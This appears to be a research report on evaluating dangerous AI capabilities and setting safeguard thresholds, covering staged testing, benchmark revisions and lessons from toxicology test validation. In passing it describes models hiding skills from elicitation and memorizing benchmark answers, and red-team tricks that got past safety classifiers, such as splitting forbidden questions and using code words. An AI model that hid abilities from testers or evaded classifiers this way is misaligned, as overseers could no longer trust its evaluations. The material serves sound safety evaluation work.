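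*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, describes the same difficulty. A company runs unacceptable risks if its policy is too lax, but a policy so strict that it triggers a clearly unwarranted pause severely harms the company and its credibility. Vague rules earn little trust, but making them too detailed too early commits staff to busywork on the wrong problems.

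Bowman proposed the LeCun test, presumably named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who is sceptical of such dangers. If the policy is well written, another developer that adopts it will behave safely even with someone in charge who thinks the risks are mostly nonsense, or will at least fail in a way that outsiders can see.

The rule "release the model if the risk is acceptable" fails the LeCun test, because the sceptic will always find the risk acceptable. The rule "apply safeguards at 60 correct answers out of 100" does better, but the sceptic could get a score of 50 by putting little effort into elicitation. The policy would therefore also have to specify the elicitation, and each added detail can go out of date. For example, if the questions leaked into the training data, harmless models might score 90, and the rule would require safeguards on all of them. An extremely strict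 policy could easily pass the LeCun test, but nobody seems to have written a moderate one that does.

As a compromise, Anthropic in 2024 fixed the goal and the approval process but left the details open. For example, the goal for its security was to stop attackers without state backing. Staff would draw up a detailed list of controls, disinterested experts would review it, and the board would approve it. This approach goes out of date more slowly than a list written years ahead, but a sceptic in charge could still choose experts likely to agree with them.

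### A cheap screen before a costly test

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, reduces costs by testing in stages. The developer starts with cheap benchmarks and sets cautious cut-offs, well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. For example, the template lists scores of 79% for experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of questions about laboratory protocols. If a model reaches any cut-off, the developer has to run more intensive tests, such as an uplift trial with safe substitute tasks.

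Imagine 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous. As in the earlier rule-out example, the cheap test sends 99% of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones on to a second test, about 510 in total. Suppose the second test identifies 95% of the dangerous models among those 510 and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

| | Safeguards for every model that passes the screen | Safeguards only if the second test confirms the danger |
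|---|---|---|
| Harmless models with safeguards | 490 | 49 |
| Dangerous models without safeguards | 0.2 | 1.2 |

With the losses from the earlier example, the second test saves 441 units of unnecessary safeguards and adds about 78 units of expected loss from misses, so it is worth running if it costs less than about 0.7 units per model. But all the extra misses come from the second test, because its only effect is to release models that the screen would have locked down. The developer therefore has to be surer of its elicitation in the second test than in the screen.

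The screen stops saving money once nearly every harmless model scores high enough to need the second test, as happened with the quick biology tests at the leading companies. The second test can also take too long. Under METR's template, a developer must halt frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the intensive tests that its security is adequate. The experiments alone took eight weeks in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

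Anthropic used the same two-stage design to reduce the computing power its classifiers need. It had found that reading a question together with its answer let a classifier cut successful attacks by more than half, but this took 50% more computing power. Anthropic therefore put a less demanding check in front of that classifier, called a probe, which reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University, and only those go on to the classifier. At these rates, a million harmless exchanges would produce roughly 55,000 flags but only 500 refusals. This many false alarms is acceptable because most users never notice them. The two-stage system was also harder to break. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

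### Warning levels on the way up

An intermediate level, like Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, lets a developer start with lighter safeguards. Suppose full safeguards cost 1 unit and remove 80% of the loss, as before, while light ones cost 0.2 and remove 50%. With the invented test's curve and a loss of 100, the developer should apply the light safeguards from a score of about 56 and switch to the full ones at about 63. Compared with the single cut-off at 60, this starts protection earlier and delays the expensive safeguards.

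Each extra level needs its own cut-off, though, and a model that improves quickly could skip a level between tests. A warning level is useful only if it leaves enough time to prepare. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and found a model to be Critical in September, so the lower level gave it about seven months to prepare.

METR's template would also let anyone calculate the margin. A developer publishes both an early-warning score, below which it is confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold, and its best estimate of how a model at the threshold would score. The margin is the difference between the two.

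### Narrower blocks and vetted users

A developer can also keep an early trigger but restrict fewer topics. In a post on Fable 5's hacking safeguards, Anthropic sorted requests into four groups. It aimed to block work with little defensive value, such as writing ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as penetration testing. It also blocked a large share of low-risk requests as a safety margin, but aimed to allow clearly benign requests, such as fixing known flaws. It tried to block requests to find new flaws only if other widely available models couldn't fulfill them, so this restriction should shrink as those models improve.

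A classifier that blocks only a narrow range of requests is easier to get around. Anthropic's testers split a forbidden question into innocent-looking pieces, or used code words such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A wide margin gives some protection against such tricks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier often reaches only requests that were harmless anyway. The tricks can also make the model less useful to an attacker. Some lowered its score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

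Another approach is to block an ability for most people and open it to users the company has vetted. OpenAI gave a small group full access to Astra's hacking abilities. The group included the US government and others responsible for critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI would not name the organisations. Anthropic has separate programmes for security staff and life scientists. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before admitting them, OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls, among other things. In describing the programme, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

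Vetting does most to ease the burden of safety margins on large, established organisations. At its launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a university laboratory in Kenya or a freelance security researcher could not have used it. Anyone who stole a vetted account would get the abilities that the safeguards were meant to withhold. Companies also have commercial reasons to favour some applicants. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue.

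Companies also need to set up identity checks in advance. The June 2026 export-control order barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### Safeguards with a review date

A developer could limit the burden of a false alarm by making the safeguards provisional and setting a date to review them. None of the precautionary activations appears to have come with such a date. The nearest case is Fable 5's biology block, which Anthropic narrowed about two months after launch.

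If the safeguards lapse when a review finds nothing new, a company that wants to be rid of them only has to avoid testing. If they continue, the review may be a formality, because nobody has much reason to pay for evidence that they are unnecessary. A useful review clause would commit the company to a particular test before the review date and specify which result would end the safeguards.

OpenAI uses a much shorter deadline of this kind. When its monitoring raises a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A 30-minute limit works for an alert because staff can examine the records immediately, whereas settling a doubt about biological weapons may take months.

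### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI might even release a Critical model under this clause. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes the clause as a reflection of growing competitive pressure.

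The case for such a clause is that safeguards on a second model prevent little harm if attackers can already use the first. A company that keeps the safeguards anyway loses customers and perhaps influence. Bowman listed staying close to the frontier among Anthropic's top priorities, subject to demanding safety constraints, because he thought the company's safety research depended on access to the most advanced technology.

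The case against it is that a series of individually reasonable decisions can leave everyone worse off. Suppose five developers have very similar models, and there is a 5% chance that all five are dangerous. Safeguards cost each developer 1 unit and, for simplicity, work perfectly. If the models are dangerous, the first one without safeguards causes a loss of 100 units and each further one adds 10. If all five developers drop their safeguards, the expected loss is 5% of 140, or 7 units. A developer that then restored its safeguards alone would spend 1 unit to reduce the expected loss by 0.5, so it has no reason to restore them. If all five restored them together, they would spend 5 units to prevent an expected loss of 7.

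OpenAI's conditions slow this process but don't prevent it. A company that only has to be stricter than the least careful developer can still loosen its safeguards a great deal. It may also be unable to confirm what a rival is doing. OpenAI, for example, paused its training without knowing what standards others applied. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause based on a similar argument about competitors. Both companies' reasoning supports common rules much more strongly than it supports any one company loosening its safeguards.

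### Cheaper safeguards and earlier triggers

The better option is to lower the cost of the safeguards. Under the rule for acting, the lowest probability of danger that justifies safeguards is proportional to their cost. Anthropic's second-generation classifiers refused 87% fewer harmless requests than the first generation did. If refusing harmless requests were the only cost of safeguards in the worked example, the same reduction would lower that cost from 1 unit to 0.13. Safeguards would then be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.16% instead of 1.25%, and the cut-off on the invented test should move from 60 to about 54. The developer would be right to accept the higher proportion of false alarms that results.

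If a developer has only a crude safeguard, though, acting early can block much more than the dangerous uses. Anthropic had no precise biology classifier ready for Fable 5, so acting early meant blocking nearly all of biology. The team that builds the classifiers therefore affects where the cut-off should be as much as the team that runs the tests does. A company that sets the cut-off before working out its safeguards will probably get both wrong.

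The cost of safeguards also determines how much a better test is worth. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and the developer should apply safeguards if it can't learn anything more about the risk. A perfect test would show that 98 out of 100 such models don't need them. That saves 0.98 units per model if safeguards cost 1 unit, but only about 0.13 if they cost 0.13. This helps explain why Anthropic no longer thinks it's important to determine exactly whether its models have crossed CB-1. A better test is worth far more where the safeguard still costs a lot, such as halting training or blocking professional biology.

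## Showing that a new evaluation can replace an old one

A better test is worth the effort only if people can tell that it is better. They find out through validation, which means gathering evidence that the test measures what its users need it to measure, reliably enough for the decision that depends on it. A developer that skips validation may attribute a change in scores to its models when the new questions caused it.

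### What to ask of a test

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. When METR moved its programming tasks to new testing software, it checked this by running the same tasks on five models with both the old software and the new. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), chance could explain the differences in task scores for three of the five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

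Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems, is meant to measure mathematical reasoning. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Its solution is therefore better evidence of skill at searching the literature than of mathematical reasoning. In a biology test, though, finding an obscure paper might be exactly the help a novice needs, so construct validity depends on what the test is for.

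Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast what happens outside the test. Written virology questions predicted poorly in the 2025 laboratory trial, where high-scoring models did not visibly help novices finish the work. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that benchmarks often fail to predict how models behave once people use them.

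Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that a test catches. If 20 models could coach a novice through making a weapon and a test flagged 19 of them, its sensitivity would be 95%. Specificity is the share of harmless models that the test clears. Both depend on the cut-off score as well as the questions. A developer can raise a test's sensitivity by lowering its cut-off, so comparing two tests means little until each has a fixed cut-off.

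### Better, cheaper or merely harder

A developer might want a new test because it measures something closer to the harm, because it costs less, or because the old one sets off too many alarms. A cheaper test only has to lead to the same decisions as the expensive one, so agreement between them is good evidence that it can serve as a replacement. But a test that measures something closer to the harm should sometimes disagree with the old one, or there would be no reason to switch. When they disagree, the two results alone can't show which is right, and the developer has to compare both with stronger evidence.

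Lower scores on a new test are not evidence that it is better than the old one. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair tasks, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer, more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too, and in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation.

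Many of those tasks reject correct solutions because their grading tests check for details that aren't in the instructions. Someone who sees only the total score can't distinguish these tasks from hard ones. Other tasks accept incomplete solutions. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones.

If a developer replaced a biology test with one this faulty and kept the cut-off at 60%, it might well get fewer alarms, but it wouldn't know whether the alarms it had eliminated were false or true.

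### Limit evals as the reference

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes limit evals, which would be a suitable reference. A limit eval is the hardest test of a dangerous capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use for important decisions.

For basic biological weapons, people with a college education but no relevant expertise would attempt laboratory tasks that mimic parts of making and releasing a weapon, especially the hardest ones. They would work with something harmless, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people but is just as difficult to handle. Only some would have the model's help. For hacking, experts typical of those in a moderately resourced state's programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part, and then disclose how they got in.

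Karnofsky wants developers to design cheap tests around the limit eval. A cheap test should measure a skill that a model must have to do well on the limit eval, so that failing the cheap test is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. A validation study can check this by looking for models that fail the cheap test but do well on the limit eval. Finding one would show that the cheap test can't be trusted to clear models.

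The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how companies move towards tests of this kind. They can start by comparing a new model with one they have already judged safe. If the new model is stronger, they test it for particular skills that experts think attackers need but lack. Once a model has those skills, companies simulate large parts of an attack from end to end. Even a simulation can mislead if it has too few participants to detect an effect.

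That is a serious problem for biology. The laboratory trial with novices is probably the nearest thing to a biological limit eval so far. Even with 153 participants, it was too small to reliably detect a doubling in the odds of success. Developers can't use such a noisy reference to classify individual models as dangerous or harmless with much confidence. Even a model that did well on a perfect limit eval might add little danger in the real world. Karnofsky argues that a developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger, because it would have no practical way to learn more.

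### Running the study

Suppose a developer wants to replace the invented test of 100 troubleshooting questions, which has a cut-off of 60. The new test is a simulation in which the model has to guide a user through failed experiments, using photographs of the results.

The developer should first write down the decision that the test will inform, such as whether to release a model without stronger biological safeguards. A test can be good enough for that decision but not for deciding whether to halt training, where a false alarm has far worse consequences. The developer should also state how many extra misses, if any, it would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

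The developer then runs both tests on the same models, with the same elicitation effort. Comparing last year's scores on the old test with this year's scores on the new one would not separate the change in tests from the change in models. Models near the old cut-off are the most useful, because the two tests are most likely to lead to different conclusions about them. The developer may have to keep old models available. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models when it last revised its time horizon, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

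The new cut-off must be fixed before anyone sees the results used to judge it. Otherwise the developer could choose whichever number clears the model it wants to sell. One way to do this is to choose the cut-off with one group of models and check it on another. METR (2024) recommends a similar separation for elicitation, in which testers improve their prompts and tools on development tasks and then score the model on different ones.

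Suppose the results for 20 models look like this:

| | New test flags the model | New test clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old test flags the model** | 8 | 5 |
| **Old test clears the model** | 1 | 6 |

The new test raises 9 alarms and the old one 13. The lower count doesn't by itself show that the new test is better, though a company tired of false alarms may see it as progress. The 14 models on which the tests agree can't show which test is better either, so the developer learns most by running the limit eval on the other six.

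Suppose the developer finds that four of the five models flagged only by the old test are harmless and the fifth is dangerous. In the worked example, safeguards caused a loss of 1 unit, and a dangerous model caused a loss of 100 without them and 20 with them. The new test therefore saves 4 units by avoiding four false alarms, but loses 79 by missing the dangerous model. If the one model flagged only by the new test is dangerous, catching it gains 79 units, and the new test is better by 4. If that model is harmless, the new test is worse by 76. Because the result depends on a single model, the developer would need to test more models before switching.

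It should also run the limit eval on a few randomly chosen models that both tests cleared, because two tests built around written or simulated advice could easily miss the same danger.

The developer then uses both tests for an overlap period and applies safeguards if either one raises an alarm. In the example, this would mean 14 alarms instead of 9, so the added burden would be at most 5 units. The developer should state in advance how the overlap will end, for instance after a certain number of new models. But if the old test already raises an alarm for every new model, all of them will get safeguards during the overlap, and the developer must rely on the limit eval to decide whether to trust the new test alone.

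### How many dangerous models a study needs

The hardest thing to establish is sensitivity, because it takes models known to be dangerous. If a test's true sensitivity is $s$, the chance that it catches all of $n$ independent dangerous models is $s^n$. A low $s$ would make a perfect record unlikely. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of $s$ at which the chance of a perfect record is only 5%:

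$$s^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Dangerous models tested, all caught | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A test that catches ten out of ten dangerous models might therefore still miss a quarter of them in the long run. To claim a sensitivity of 95%, a developer needs the test to catch 59 out of 59 dangerous models, or 92 out of 93. The rule-out example assumed a sensitivity of 99%, which would take 299 out of 299.

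The decision may not require that much. In the same example, specialists gave a model a 2% chance of being dangerous before the test, and failing the test was enough to clear it as long as sensitivity was above 69%. A study could establish that with nine dangerous models if the test caught all of them. But if specialists had started at 10%, the test would need a sensitivity of about 94%, and the study would need 52 dangerous models. As models get stronger, a clearance has to be more convincing, so validating the test takes a larger number of dangerous models.

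Nobody has 52 models known to be able to help a novice make a weapon, and in biology nobody has shown conclusively that even one model can.

### What can stand in for a dangerous model

Human experts are one possibility. Karnofsky suggests checking whether experts can help less experienced people while communicating as a model would, for example by instant message. A developer could recruit experts who have coached novices through a harmless laboratory task in this way and give those experts the new test. If the test is sensitive, nearly all of them should score above the cut-off.

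This could expose a badly placed cut-off. Anthropic's cut-off for Claude Opus 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test was the average score of expert virologists. If all those virologists could coach a novice, it would miss roughly half of them. A model that knows the literature but can't interpret a failed experiment might still score above the average, so the cut-off could also be too low for models. Experts are imperfect stand-ins for models because a person's knowledge is deep and narrow while a model's is broad and uneven, and a test may detect one kind of knowledge and miss the other.

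A developer could also train models to be good at some harmless laboratory skill, confirm it with a limit eval for that skill, and check whether the new test identifies them. Training some of them to hide the skill would also test the elicitation. But versions of one model share most of their strengths and blind spots, so thirty of them provide less evidence than thirty independent models. Suppose a study has 60 trained models in 12 families of five, and the results within each family have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual rule of thumb, the 60 models carry about as much information as $60/(1 + 4 \times 0.5) = 20$ independent models. If the test identified all 60, the result would support a sensitivity of 86%, compared with 95% if the models were independent.

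For hacking, the developer can use real cases. GPT-6 Astra attacked a well-protected browser and operating system while experts watched, and the developer can give other models the same task. But very strong models are easy to detect. A test that flags Astra might miss a model that is only just dangerous enough to matter, so a study made up mostly of models like Astra would overestimate the test's sensitivity.

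Stand-ins can provide stronger evidence that a test is bad than that it is good. If a test caught only seven of ten stand-ins, that would be enough to reject a claim of 95% sensitivity, at least for the stand-ins. If it caught all ten, it might still miss the real cases they represent.

### What happens to an old cut-off when a test changes

Recent revisions to several well-known AI benchmarks altered the scores of models that had stayed the same. None of these benchmarks is a weapons test, and the cut-offs below are invented.

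#### New tasks for the time horizon

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a task was confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

| Model | Old time horizon (minutes) | New time horizon (minutes) | Change |
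|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

If a developer had set its cut-off at three hours, switching to the new evaluation would have moved GPT-5 from safely below it to well above it. Converting the cut-off to the new scale doesn't settle whether GPT-5 exceeds it, because the result depends on how much scores near three hours rose. If they rose by the same percentage as Claude Opus 4.5's, the new cut-off should be 199 minutes, and GPT-5 is over it. If they rose by the same percentage as GPT-5's, it should be 279 minutes, and GPT-5 is under it.

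METR believes the revised task set is better, and it gives more precise estimates for strong models. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions don't measure quite the same thing. METR keeps both versions on its website, which would let a developer keep using the old scale during an overlap period.

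Safety margins have to change too. On the old tasks, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days since 2023, and on the new ones, every 131 days. At the faster rate, it grows by a factor of 2.6 in six months instead of 2.1. A developer that tests twice a year and wants to catch a model before it reaches the danger point should therefore set its alert threshold at 38% of that point instead of 47%.

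#### The March correction

METR then found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The fitting procedure penalised steep curves, which made every model's success rate seem to fall more gradually with task length than it did. Fixing this on 3 March 2026 lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A correction like this needs no new testing, since METR can recalculate everything from the original results. Whether a developer should change its cut-off depends on how it was set. If it was set at "20% above Claude Opus 4.6", the developer should recalculate it along with the model's score. If it was set at eight hours because specialists thought tasks of that length marked the start of real danger, it should stay at eight hours, and some models that used to be above it may now be below it.

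METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) then examined how much other reasonable choices would matter. Claude Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive case, with a time horizon of about 12 hours:

- Counting only the tasks that METR has kept private lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks on which the model did unusually well explain the gap.
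- Allowing for errors in the estimated task lengths might lower it by around 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When people attempt a task, about 80% of their times fall within a factor of three of its estimated true length.
- Changing all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowers it to 9 hours. The curve no longer has to bend to fit those failures, so it becomes steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

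The last result is a problem for using the time horizon as a cut-off. If safeguards applied above ten hours, a model that got better at easy tasks could drop below the cut-off and no longer need them. A developer could avoid this by using the share of long tasks that a model completes, which always rises when the model does better on them. METR notes that estimates from reasonable alternative curves mostly fall within its wide confidence intervals, and considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

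#### Faulty answers and remembered ones

When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed every candidate problem, and 500 passed. By early 2026 the best score had stalled at around 80%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had often failed across 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most of the faults were grading tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features that the task didn't mention.

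That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If an honest model failed all of them, it could not score above about 84%, however capable it was. A developer's cut-off of 85% would have been almost impossible to trigger.

Memorization, by contrast, raised scores. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the instructions alone, and in one case its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software it was repairing. Because both faults vary from model to model, no formula can correct an old threshold on this test, and the developer has to set a new one using an audited test.

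#### Corrected mathematics problems

FrontierMath had a simpler fault, which was errors in the problems themselves. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 in the set. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article that draws on several leaderboards, reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest problems rose from about 35% to 72.5%, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The two scores come from different occasions and have wide margins of error, but the size of the increase suggests that the old version marked many correct answers wrong.

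A cut-off of 50% on the old version would have missed a model that scores well above 50% on the new one. If both versions do rank models in the same order, a developer could carry over the cut-off by finding which models the old cut-off separated and placing the new cut-off between those models' new scores. This keeps past decisions consistent, but it also carries over any mistake in the original cut-off.

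An earlier correction shows why developers should keep complete records of their tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that in January 2026, two of the hardest problems turned out to be faulty. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI re-graded the answers models had already given. The other was badly stated, and Epoch AI had to run it again on every model that had scored over 10%.

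#### One model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which treats every company's models alike and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. It scored 99.9% on the same puzzles in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

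OpenAI had found a similar effect in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when two settings were enabled. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex already use both. A malicious customer would therefore have them too, which matters for a safety decision. The standard set-up compares companies more fairly, but testing with OpenAI's settings comes closer to showing what an attacker could get out of the model.

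A cut-off of 80% would therefore clear Astra in one set-up and flag it in the other, so a cut-off has to specify the software as well as the score. TNW, which follows the field closely, admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. ARC Prize now reports both results for each model and labels them clearly.

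### What a report has to include

Nobody outside a company can judge a replacement test without details like these. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, calls for better reporting of construct validity and provides a checklist for benchmark designers. It warns that an unnoticed gap between a task and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to policies that lack good evidence.

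A report on a dangerous-capability test has to go further, because a company will act on the score. The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice covers much of what such a report needs, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, whether they treated all models alike, what they compared the scores with and how uncertain the results are. It also recommends some separation between the people who develop a model and those who assess it. But it describes what companies do and leaves each free to choose its own methods.

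To justify replacing one test with another, a company would also have to report the decision that depends on the tests, both cut-offs, and the date it set the new one. It would have to give the version of each test, the software and settings, and the results for every model it ran, including those on which the tests disagreed. It would also have to explain how it knew that any of those models were dangerous.

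The need for secrecy is an obstacle, since publishing questions about pathogens could help an attacker and would let the answers leak into training data. But much of the other information about an evaluation can be public. Epoch AI has released only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, but it has published how many it corrected, how many it removed and when.

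## How toxicology and medicine approve replacement tests

Even if a company published all these details, readers could still disagree about whether they were good enough, because nobody has agreed on rules for replacing one AI danger test with another. Toxicologists and drug regulators have such rules, and they rely on proxies too. A manufacturer can't sell a shampoo ingredient just to see whether it causes allergies, and a drug company would rather measure blood pressure than wait years to count strokes.

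### The rules for a chemical test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, publishes guidelines for testing chemicals. OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005) explains how a new test can become a guideline. The test has to be reliable within and between laboratories. It also has to be relevant, meaning it measures or predicts the effect people care about, for a specific purpose.

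The document adopts eight principles from a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden. The people proposing a test should:

1. explain why scientists and regulators need it;
2. show how the thing it measures relates to the harm, and describe its limits;
3. publish a detailed protocol, including the rule that turns results into a verdict;
4. show how much results vary within and between laboratories;
5. try it on reference chemicals, preferably under codes that hide their identity from staff;
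6. compare its performance with existing data, including data from the species of concern;
7. make all the supporting data available for review;
8. normally, follow the OECD's standards for laboratory practice.

Scientists who did not help develop the test and do not stand to gain from its success then review the evidence. To be accepted, a new test should protect people or the environment at least as well as existing methods do, but it doesn't have to be perfect. The existing methods may not be very good either. The OECD acknowledges that its guidelines rest largely on older tests that regulators accepted without formal validation by modern criteria.

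In the United States, the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM) organises these reviews for the federal agencies. It can only recommend a test, and each agency then decides whether the test suits the products it regulates.

### A mouse test for skin allergy

The first test to go through ICCVAM's process was the local lymph node assay, which detects chemicals that cause skin allergies. Laboratories had used guinea pigs to detect these chemicals for more than 65 years. Staff exposed the animals to a chemical, exposed them again later, and judged by eye how red and swollen the skin became.

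The new test measures an earlier step in the allergy. Staff put the chemical on the ears of mice for three days, and later use a radioactive label to measure how much the immune cells in nearby lymph nodes are multiplying. They calculate a stimulation index:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{\text{average radioactivity in treated mice}}{\text{average radioactivity in untreated mice}}$$

An index of 3 or more counts as a positive result. The test causes the animals less distress than the guinea-pig test does. It also takes about a week rather than three to four, according to The Rose Sheet's *Animal testing*.

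Scientists at Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca proposed the test, so companies that needed to test chemicals supplied much of the evidence. ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay* (1999) contains the outside panel's review of data on 209 chemicals. Only some of those had results from other tests to compare with:

| Comparison | Chemicals | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse test and standard guinea-pig tests | 97 | 89% |
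| Mouse test and human data | 74 | 72% |
| Standard guinea-pig tests and human data | 57 | 72% |

Of the 57 chemicals with mouse, guinea-pig and human data, the mouse and guinea-pig tests each classified 41 correctly. The mouse test missed 15 of the 54 human allergens and the guinea-pig tests missed 16. The guinea-pig tests were also a crude proxy, and the panel knew of no review of them as rigorous as the one the mouse test was getting.

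If the mouse test's backers had compared it only with the guinea-pig tests, they would have reported 89% agreement, and nobody would have seen how many human allergens both tests missed. The two tests probably share many of their mistakes. If each were right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree on only about 60% of chemicals ($0.72^2 + 0.28^2$). The 89% comes from a different set of chemicals, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the errors are not independent.

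The human data had a serious weakness because 68 of the 74 chemicals were allergens. A useless test that labeled every chemical an allergen would have been 92% accurate. The mouse test correctly identified four of the six non-allergens, which is compatible with a true specificity anywhere from 22% to 96%. The OECD warns about this problem in general. Human evidence often comes from accidents and workplace exposures, and few people collect data on harmless chemicals.

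#### A cut-off fitted to the old test

The scientists who proposed the mouse test called the cut-off of 3 arbitrary, though they had based it on experience with known allergens. ICCVAM's analysts tried others on the chemicals for which they had suitable data:

| Cut-off | Agreement with guinea-pig tests (105 chemicals) | Agreement with human data (60 chemicals) | Human allergens caught, out of 54 |
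|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 78% | 68% | 39 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 70% | 39 |
| 3.0 | 83% | 65% | 35 |
| 3.5 | 82% | 65% | 35 |
| 4.0 | 82% | 63% | 33 |

A cut-off of 3 agreed best with the guinea pig results, and the panel kept it but asked laboratories to also consider statistical significance and the effect of dose. A cut-off of 2.5 would have identified four more human allergens and wrongly flagged one more harmless chemical. Those numbers are too small to prove that 2.5 was better, but they show how choosing a cut-off to match an older test can make the new test worse at predicting human reactions.

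#### What the panel approved

The panel unanimously recommended the mouse test as a replacement, with conditions. Laboratories had to record results for each animal instead of pooling them, and include a known allergen in every study to check that the test was working. The panel also wanted an audit of at least three of the original studies.

It was less satisfied with the blinding. In the only study that used coded chemicals, four laboratories agreed on 18 of 25. The same laboratories had agreed on all eight chemicals in an earlier study where they knew what they were testing. The coded chemicals may have been harder to classify, but the difference should still concern an AI company that knows which model it is grading, because that knowledge could affect the result.

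The mouse test was also known to miss nickel sulfate, a common allergen, and to flag a detergent that irritates skin without causing an allergy. The test's backers thought the nickel result was unimportant because no new metals were being developed. The panel disagreed because the petroleum industry develops new additives that contain metals. In its final recommendation, ICCVAM kept the guinea-pig tests for metals and strong irritants.

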